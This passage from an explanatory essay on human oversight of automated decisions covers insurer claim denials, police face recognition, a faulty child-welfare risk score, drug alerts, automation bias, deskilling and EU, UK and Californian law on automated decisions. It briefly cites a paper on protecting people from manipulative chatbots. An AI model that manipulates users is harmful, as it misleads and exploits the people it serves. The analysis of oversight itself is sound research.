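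Cigna built the system because of costs. Former executives said an ordinary denial cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the bills. Under the threshold formula, a review that costs as much as the error it might prevent can never save money, so Cigna had been paying such claims without reviewing them. PxDx made denying them cheap too. In 2014, the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. These savings exclude the losses of patients and doctors who should have been paid, and a company that leaves those losses out of *L* has less reason to review its denials.

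Appeals reveal few of the errors, because most people don't appeal. Cigna estimated in a document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica later reported a congressional committee chair's figures for a different kind of claim, requests for advance approval under Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans. Patients appealed about one in five of those denials and won about 80% of the appeals. Appeals therefore overturned about 16% of all those denials, but the four fifths that nobody appealed went untested. If 5% of PxDx denials were appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, the share of wrong denials could be anything from 4% to 99%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

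One patient who did appeal was a physician whose insurance didn't pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. This case shows that the system could wrongly deny a claim and that a second internal review could miss the error, but one case can't show how often either happened.

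A lawsuit can test leaked information, though it may take years. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge let part of a case against Cigna proceed. For that purpose the judge assumed the allegations were true, including the 1.2 seconds, so the ruling doesn't establish that they are. The judge did look at evidence on one point, and found no genuine dispute that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under its proposed schedule, the parties would argue until March 2027 about whether the case can cover other patients as a class action.

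### Candidate lists in police work

Police face recognition is a clear example of people choosing from a ranked list. An officer submits a picture, often from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces from a database of driving licence or booking photos, with a similarity score for each. An examiner either picks a candidate, whose name goes to an investigator, or decides that none fits. Police policies commonly describe the result as a lead that officers must confirm with other evidence.

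In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he had not committed. Facial recognition software had returned an old licence photo of him, ranked ninth on its list. The examiner had therefore not simply accepted the top-ranked candidate, but had still chosen from faces that the software selected for their resemblance to the thief. A security contractor who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft in person then picked Williams from a set of photos the police showed her.

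Face recognition finds people who look like the culprit, and a witness may choose the wrong person because of the same resemblance. This witness's choice may therefore not have been the separate piece of evidence the police took it to be. If 60% of leads are right, and a witness picks a guilty suspect out of a lineup 60% of the time, the strength of the identification depends on how often she would pick an innocent one.

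| Innocent suspect | Chance that the witness picks him | Chance that a suspect she picks is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Found by ordinary police work | 10% | 90% |
| Found because he resembles the culprit | 40% | 69% |

If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, even if the first one has a high similarity score.

In *Arrested by AI* (2025), The Washington Post examined records from 23 police departments that kept enough detail about their use of face recognition. Fifteen had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, often against their own policies. The reporters also counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States. These figures show that a policy of treating matches only as leads does not ensure that anyone looks for more evidence. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many leads were right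 or how many wrong ones officers dropped.

Some records suggest that examiners can be selective. New York City's police department reported that its examiners received 9,850 requests in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, about one in four. They therefore didn't forward a name after every search, though the figures don't measure how many of those names were right. In 2025, the department arrested a man who was about eight inches taller than the person the victim had described. Checking his height against the victim's description should have caught the error and required no expertise in comparing faces.

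In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. With adult faces, they made errors more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. Working with ranked lists for years evidently doesn't teach people to judge them, perhaps because passport officers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong.

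Newer rules address the evidence police need after face recognition returns a list of candidates. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest someone based only on a face recognition result or a lineup that follows directly from one. A Maryland law that took effect the same year also requires independent evidence before a match can help justify an arrest. The Detroit rule is more specific about lineups and would have excluded the identification that led to Williams's arrest.

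### A faulty score that people did not always follow

The best real-world evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at its child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. The highest-risk reports are also labeled "mandatory," and workers need a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation.

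The county later found that the tool had misread some records, often as zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data, which also covered the period before the tool, included 11,802 reports. The fault allowed a study that researchers could not ethically have arranged, since they would have had to give workers false scores about children on purpose.

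Workers investigated 66% of the cases labeled "mandatory", but only 57% of the labeled cases whose correct score would not have triggered the label. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Later events partly support these choices. Among investigated families in the same score range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

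The difference between 66% and 57% is modest. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, workers would have followed about 68% of the right ones. Treating the recalculated label as correct gives a catch rate of 43% and a false override rate of 32%, or a *d′* of only about 0.3. However, the recalculated label measures only one kind of risk, so it isn't really the right answer. A worker can sensibly investigate a family with a lower score because of what the caller said, or close a high-scoring case because a colleague has just visited.

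De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still open the original records, where the family's history was correct. The support worker, by contrast, sees only the same faulty order record that the ranker uses. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A worker who read the records and ignored the score would have departed from wrong scores more often, so the result doesn't show that workers knew the tool was broken.

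Among cases that should have carried the "mandatory" label, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. The displayed score can't fully account for the rise, because with the tool in use the rate was about the same whether the score shown was high or far too low. Perhaps the tool's arrival led workers to study the records more closely.

The recalculated scores may also have included some information that staff recorded only after the decision, such as a change in who was suspected of harming a child. Workers would then seem to have noticed more errors than they did. De-Arteaga and colleagues knew that some records had changed, but thought these changes were unlikely to have affected scores as much as the fault did.

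Like the Home Office, Allegheny County made disagreement harder. Its workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject the highest scores, but they still rejected a third of them. This complicates the criticism of the Home Office, because an obstacle probably makes people disagree less but doesn't by itself reduce review to a formality.

### Doctors who dismiss most alerts

In hospitals, reviewers often err in the other direction. Doctors in many hospitals dismiss most of the warnings that prescribing software gives about allergies, drug interactions and doses that may be too high. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found override rates from 49% to 96%.

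Override rates don't reliably show whether a person controls the decision, whether it is a doctor who overrides nearly every alert or a clerk who overrides almost none. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts and judged whether the overrides in a sample were appropriate. Two kinds of alert had almost the same override rate. The last column is calculated from the other two.

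| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode the allergy and kidney alerts at similar rates. They were mostly right to override the allergy alerts, which were often irrelevant, but most of the kidney alerts they overrode gave good advice. The override rates alone would not have shown this difference.

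As with the Polish profiles, if the machine's error rate is known, the override rate limits how accurate the human review could have been. If *o* is the override rate and *e* is the share of alerts that are wrong, doctors must have dismissed at least (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*) of the correct alerts whenever *o* is larger than *e*. An override rate of 90% is compatible with perfect review if 90% of the alerts are wrong. If half are wrong, the same override rate means doctors dismissed at least 80% of the correct alerts.

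People may approve most prompts or dismiss most alerts for the same reason. Claude Code users, who approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, and doctors who click past alerts both see many interruptions that don't matter. Both habitually click whatever lets them keep working. A support worker might therefore approve refunds by reflex if she has to confirm each one, but dismiss the warning by reflex if a pop-up questions each refund she has already written.

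### What long use does to reviewers

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can wear away the skills people need to supervise it. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including what to do when the machine fails. The operator then gets less practice but has to take over in the most difficult situations. Bainbridge added that the first generation of supervisors may do well because they learned the work by hand, but their successors won't have had that training.

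Sending only the doubtful cases to a person can therefore weaken that person's judgment over time. A support worker who sees only difficult complaints no longer sees the routine ones that taught her what a normal order looks like. A shop that estimated the share of errors she caught in her first month might find that share lower after two years, even if the complaints had not changed.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They contend that using an agent weakens the abilities people need to oversee it, and that people who learn a task with an agent may never acquire those abilities. They cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was right if it passed its tests. These habits can let errors through, but they don't prove a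 loss of skill, because they may be shortcuts that developers would drop when necessary. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't measure whether a reviewer catches fewer errors.

A more direct test is to measure how well people work without AI after they have used it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

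| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so a decline in skill would be worrying. Perhaps they had come to rely on the software to point out growths and searched less actively without it.

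But the study did not randomize when doctors started using AI, and other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed or seen patients with fewer adenomas. The last row of the table supports this doubt, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Loss of skill could explain this only if it outweighed the increase in detection that AI is supposed to provide. Three months is also a short time for highly experienced doctors to lose a skill. The study is a good reason to monitor unaided performance, but it doesn't establish how much of the decline AI caused.

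The Allegheny workers may have benefited from the training that Bainbridge worried later generations would lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's introduction would catch the same errors. The county could test this by hiding the score for a sample of calls and comparing how well newer and longer-serving workers decide without it.

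## When the law counts a decision as human

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, which at $30 an hour would cost about one cent. Lawmakers who restrict automated decisions must decide whether such a brief sign-off makes a decision human. If it does, a company can escape the restrictions by paying someone to click "Approve". The people affected then lose the protections that apply to automated decisions without getting a real review.

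Most of these laws cover only decisions with serious consequences, and the $180 coffee-machine refund may not qualify. Suppose instead that the shop sells the machine on credit. For each application, the AI ranks four answers: approve, approve with a lower limit, ask for payslips, or refuse. The shop can present them in any of the seven designs.

### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

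The leading interpretation is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what it held about her and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

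The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision by SCHUFA if the score "plays a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. It relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Under a narrower reading, nobody would have owed the woman an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculates a score. An agency may therefore produce such scores only under one of the exceptions, whether or not anyone complains.

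Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the ruling depends heavily on the German court's description of what lenders do. The judges set no percentage above which reliance becomes decisive. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) interpret the judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to decide differently.

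### Applying the ruling to a recommendation label

If the shop buys its rankings from another company, its position is much like that of the banks. A "Recommended" label beside "refuse" that workers almost always follow has the same effect as a low score, so the ranking company may be the one making the decision. If the shop runs its own ranker, part of the court's reasoning no longer applies, because the shop produces the ranking, makes the final decision and can explain both. The label could still determine the outcome, but the ruling doesn't settle how a court would treat a company that does both the ranking and the deciding.

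A high rate of following the label is also ambiguous evidence, because a careful worker rarely has reason to depart from a good ranker. She and a colleague who never opens a file could both follow the label in "almost all cases". The shop would have stronger evidence if it hid the label on a random sample of applications and its workers still reached the same answers from the file.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The rewrite would let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The campaign group EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed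 position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing article remains in force.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

SCHUFA concerned a score that one company sent to another. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already ruled on decisions made within one company, Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers demanded the data behind the decisions. According to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*, Uber said that a risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after the software flagged it. But nobody had spoken to the drivers, and Uber could give no example or figures to show that the team had ever contacted a blocked driver before making a final decision.

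The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated. Fountain Court, a set of London barristers' chambers, notes that this overturned the lower court's decision on this question. The team may have examined some cases properly, but a company that claims human review has to be able to show what the reviewers did. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a penalty of €584,000 in October 2023, after Uber failed to comply with the ruling.

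A linked judgment dealt with Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator's summary, its drivers had asked about ride allocation, their earnings profiles and a "fraud probability score". Across the judgments, the court treated several such processes, as well as deactivation, as automated decisions. A fraud score can therefore count as an automated decision even if it is only one step towards a sanction.

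The Amsterdam cases were about drivers' access to information, but in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for the automated decisions themselves. The fine followed complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software had automatically suspended accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final decision.

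Timing was central to the regulator's complaint. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, says that a human should have reviewed the decisions before they took effect. A driver who wins an appeal after two weeks has still lost two weeks of income. A shop that refuses credit automatically and offers a review afterwards has the same problem.

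In a 2026 collective claim that would apply Article 22 more widely, the organisation WIE International alleges that Uber also breaks the rule when its software sets drivers' pay and chooses which driver is offered each ride. If the allegation is right, ride allocation is a clear case of automatic selection.

### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. It regulates certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, education, asylum and credit scoring, and a company can't usually escape by having a person make the final decision. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to

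- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This addresses the problem with the candidate lists in police work, but legislators may exempt police and border authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

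The Act places part of the responsibility on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

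According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 appears to be the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, and the drafting history doesn't explain why the legislators chose only this one. They also find that the duties don't match the causes of automation bias. The provider, which controls the interface and the instructions, must enable awareness of the bias, but the deployer sets the workload, training and pace. In the shop, the software company could put a warning beside every label while the shop allows twenty seconds per application.

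Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes. They also argue that a provider cannot comply just by handing over a notice, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. This reading gives the article some force, but no court has yet adopted it.

A provider can also judge for itself that its system is not high-risk, for instance because the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can still defer to a tool meant only to support their decision. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a credit ranker that evaluates each applicant would remain high-risk.

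### Why automation bias is hard to prove

A rejected applicant can almost never show from one decision that automation bias caused the refusal, because a worker who agreed with the label may have had good reasons. Psychologists establish the bias through experiments with many decisions, and doing that with the shop's process for a lawsuit would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine the shop's instructions to workers and the time stamps on their decisions. An average of 1.2 seconds per decision would be useful evidence, but an average of three minutes would prove very little, since the worker could have read the file and still deferred to the label.

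A court may not know the right answer either. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, whose signal-detection account of oversight depends on knowing which outputs were wrong. An AI selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The provider has defined fairness as a selection rate for women of at least 80% of the rate for men, and here it is 75%. An overseer could still call the result fair, and inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If people can reasonably disagree about whether the output was wrong, they can also reasonably disagree about whether the overseer made a mistake by accepting it.

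Laux and Ruschemeier also see the opposite risk. A provider that has to guard only against overreliance may design its system to make reviewers doubt its recommendations, and they may then reject good ones. The shop's catch rate and false override rate would both rise, and a worker who distrusted a correct "approve" could deny credit to an applicant who deserved it. Perhaps the legislators preferred human errors to machine errors on principle. Laux and Ruschemeier would rather the Act's technical standards referred to current research on all the relevant biases, including algorithm aversion.

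Compliance with the AI Act doesn't make a decision human under the GDPR. Even if a shop trains its workers, warns them about automation bias and gives them full authority, a court could still find that the label determined the outcome.

### The British and Californian tests

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. California's privacy agency completed rules on the same question in 2025.

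| | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 5 February 2026, not retroactive | Rules in force since 1 January 2026, with duties for automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| What the person must do for the decision to count as human | Have meaningful involvement in it | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
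| What follows if it is automated | Usually allowed if people receive information and can respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result; stricter limits for sensitive data such as health | Notice beforehand, access to an explanation and a right to opt out, with exceptions, including one for businesses that offer an appeal to a person |

The British regulator, the ICO, gives more detail in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer needs training, discretion and the authority to alter the decision, and must consider the relevant data. She must review every decision before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by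 a statutory code.

Earlier calculations found it cheapest to send reviewers only the doubtful cases, but on the ICO's reading, all the other significant decisions are then automated. The shop may still work this way in Britain if it provides the safeguards. The guidance also excludes simple rules that a person set in advance, such as which payment cards a business accepts, because the software then applies a human decision.

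A worker can read all four replies that the shop's AI ranks for a customer. But when a recruiter's AI ranks 300 applicants and the recruiter reads only the first 20, the software may have rejected the other 280, even though a person chose the successful applicant. Lawyers at Edwin Coe call candidate-ranking tools a textbook example of automated decision-making.

California's test is narrower than the one in SCHUFA. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, while an early draft also covered technology that was a key factor in one. If a reviewer meets the three conditions, the rules don't cover the decision, even if she follows the label nearly every time. The rules apply to lending, though some lenders' data is exempt because a federal law already protects it.

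Both the British and the Californian tests would catch a doctor who signs without opening the file. They work less well for the strong form of automation bias, in which the reviewer reads everything and still defers. Most of the analysts in the farming trial would probably have passed, since they understood the methods, worked with the data and could overrule the agent. Yet they usually chose the option it favoured. The SCHUFA test fits that case better because it depends on how much the machine's output influences the result, but it can also catch a careful reviewer who agrees with a good machine.

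Clearer definitions don't guarantee that organisations will follow them. In a draft impact assessment from May 2026, the ICO reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### When an oversight rule protects the system

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, thinks better definitions will not solve the problem. He compared 41 policies that require human oversight with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies also do harm, because an agency can answer every objection to a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who has the last word. The Home Office's reply that a human remains responsible for each immigration decision fits this description.

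Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and present evidence that its reviewers can catch the algorithm's errors. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the algorithm.

The experiments on deference solidly support the first half of Green's argument, but Allegheny County's workers did notice some faulty scores, so oversight doesn't always fail. The second half is harder to test because nobody can observe whether an agency would have abandoned its algorithm if it couldn't have promised human oversight. Green's remedy doesn't depend on the answer, since an agency should be able to show that its safeguard works either way.

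Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator, such as a reviewer, absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude lost control. Much of the discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes, though they had so little practice because of automation.

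The same pattern appeared after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent operators from becoming complacent. Elish objects to ending the inquiry with the operator, even when the operator is at fault.

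A credit worker who gets a recommendation label and has twenty seconds to review each application is in a similar position. Her name is logged on every refusal, so she appears responsible for decisions she had no time to make. A rule that requires a named reviewer can therefore make accountability worse unless it also holds the manager who set the quota responsible.

### Reasons for a human decision besides accuracy

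Even if the AI makes fewer errors than the shop's workers, an applicant may have a claim to a human decision. Part of that claim is *contestability*, the chance to challenge a decision and have someone take the challenge seriously. For example, an applicant might have missed three payments because she was in hospital. If the ranker has no field for that, she needs someone who can listen, decide that it matters and change the decision.

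A right to challenge the result afterwards covers some of this, but the applicant has to do the work. If wrongly refused applicants appealed at the 5% rate that Cigna expected for its denials, appeals would correct at most 50 of 1,000 wrong refusals. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of them would stop 136 before they went out, although paying her to read every application would cost far more than handling appeals.

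People also have a right to an explanation. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a customer was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in many high-risk decisions, including those that a person formally makes.

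The reasons don't necessarily have to come from a human. Software that applies a published rule can report exactly why it refused someone, while a person may give reasons that had little to do with the decision. In the farming trial, for example, the analysts often repeated the agent's arguments but seldom mentioned the agent. An applicant learns less from a worker's polished account of a choice that the label determined than from an accurate printout of the software's reasons.

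A worker can also be held accountable for a refusal. She can answer questions about it, apologise and face consequences, which a ranking model can't do. This accountability is valuable only if she had the power to decide otherwise. Without that power, she is what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

These arguments can justify human decisions that don't improve accuracy, but a worker who overrides a correct "approve" also wrongs someone. The arguments are strongest for refusals and sanctions, where the person affected has something to contest, and weak for approvals that nobody wants to challenge. They support having a reviewer who hears objections and can act on them, but not one who only signs the decision.

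### The seven designs under each law

The table below applies the legal tests to the shop's credit applications. It assumes that a trained worker with authority to disagree reads each file whenever the design lets her. If she approves the machine's choice without reading the file, all three laws probably treat the decision as automated. No court has ruled on these interfaces, so the entries between the first and last rows are predictions. The AI Act has no column because its high-risk duties will apply to a credit ranker under any of the designs.

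| Design | EU, Article 22 | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered list | Human | Human | Human |
| Ranked list | Automated if the order determines the result in almost all cases | Human | Human |
| Recommendation label | Automated if workers almost always follow it | Human | Human |
| Confidence badge | Automated if the figure plays the role of a SCHUFA score | Human | Human |
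| Preselection | Automated if the selection almost always stands | Human if she reviews the file before pressing "Send" | Human if she analyses the file before pressing "Send" |
| Veto window | Automated if the countdown ends without a review, and possibly even after one if she almost never steps in | Automated unless she reviews the file before the countdown ends | Automated unless she analyses the file before the countdown ends |
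| Automatic selection | Automated | Automated | Automated |

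## Tests of ways to keep human review effective

A trained worker who reads every file and has authority to disagree would satisfy most legal tests for a human decision, but she could still miss most of the AI's errors. Researchers have tried to help reviewers catch more of them, for example by making reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice or by warning them that it makes mistakes. Employers can also change the reviewer's job by auditing her approvals or limiting how many complaints she handles. Most experiments have tested changes to what reviewers see on screen and when, and there is less evidence on changes to the job.

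### Deciding before the advice appears

A worker who sees the "Recommended" label first may look only for reasons to agree with it. *Cognitive forcing* makes her think before she can accept the advice. The simplest way to do this is to have her choose a reply before she sees the label.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known positive result. Online workers saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often the 199 participants in the analysis identified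 the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With forcing, people followed 48% of the wrong AI suggestions, down from 64%. This undid only part of the harm, since people without AI did much better on the same meals.

The first row suggests that forcing also made people about 5 percentage points less accurate when the AI was right. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so a gain of 19 points on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. The figures pool the three designs, so they don't show how much deciding first contributed.

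*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking.

### A failing AI for heart sounds

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested deciding first with 48 physicians and final-year medical students, with the students making up more than a third of the group. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In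 the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is also the catch rate, the share of AI errors that physicians caught. It was 52% for the physicians who answered first and 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

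Deciding first may not have done any harm. The difference in the last block could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.09, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations), and the groups did equally well over the whole experiment. But by the same calculation, a benefit of more than about 2 percentage points in the last block is unlikely.

The physicians' first answers, given before they saw the AI's, help explain the failure. These answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but the physicians became less confident in them. In the last three blocks, the first answers were more accurate than those given with AI, so the physicians had often heard enough to answer correctly but gave up some of their right answers after seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI.

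This explanation is tentative, but it fits a result from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 27 students solved visual puzzles and then saw an AI's answers. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, students were more likely to switch if they had been less confident in their own.

After the experiment, only 12.5% of the physicians reported that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the figure rose to 37.5%.

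### When a first answer can help

If a task has only two possible answers, a reviewer who decides first stops an error only if her first answer is right and she keeps it. Assuming that she never abandons an answer the AI agrees with, her catch rate is

*C* = *a* × *k*,

where *a* is her unaided accuracy on the cases that the AI gets wrong, and *k* is the share of her right answers there that she keeps after seeing the AI's.

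Deciding first can raise *a* if it makes her read evidence she would otherwise have skipped, but it can't supply knowledge or evidence she lacks. If the faulty order record misleads both her and the ranker, *a* is zero, and she catches nothing however firmly she sticks to her answer. The ranker's agreement may even reassure her. The emissions workers who didn't know the accounting rules would probably also have started with a wrong answer. In the heart-sound trial, by contrast, the main problem was a low *k*.

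Telling reviewers not to defer to the AI would not solve this, because deferring is often sensible. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on her own and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. They would then disagree on 27% of recordings, and the AI would be right in 24 of every 27 disagreements, so a physician who trusted the advertised figure had good reason to defer. Once the AI's real accuracy fell to 50%, however, she would have been right in three out of four disagreements.

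When the support worker's choice differs from the label, the case deserves another look, though the disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. The shop could have her phone the customer or ask the warehouse before she sends anything. With four drafts, she and the ranker can both be wrong and still disagree, so this rule would catch some errors that it would miss in a task with only two answers.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

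A warning takes much less time than a second decision. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells. The AI was wrong on all ten pictures in which one particular colour had a 60% majority, and right on the other 50.

In the first experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make errors. The third also included a group who worked without AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the pictures that the AI got wrong.

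| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2 (198 people online) | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| 3 (243 people online) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

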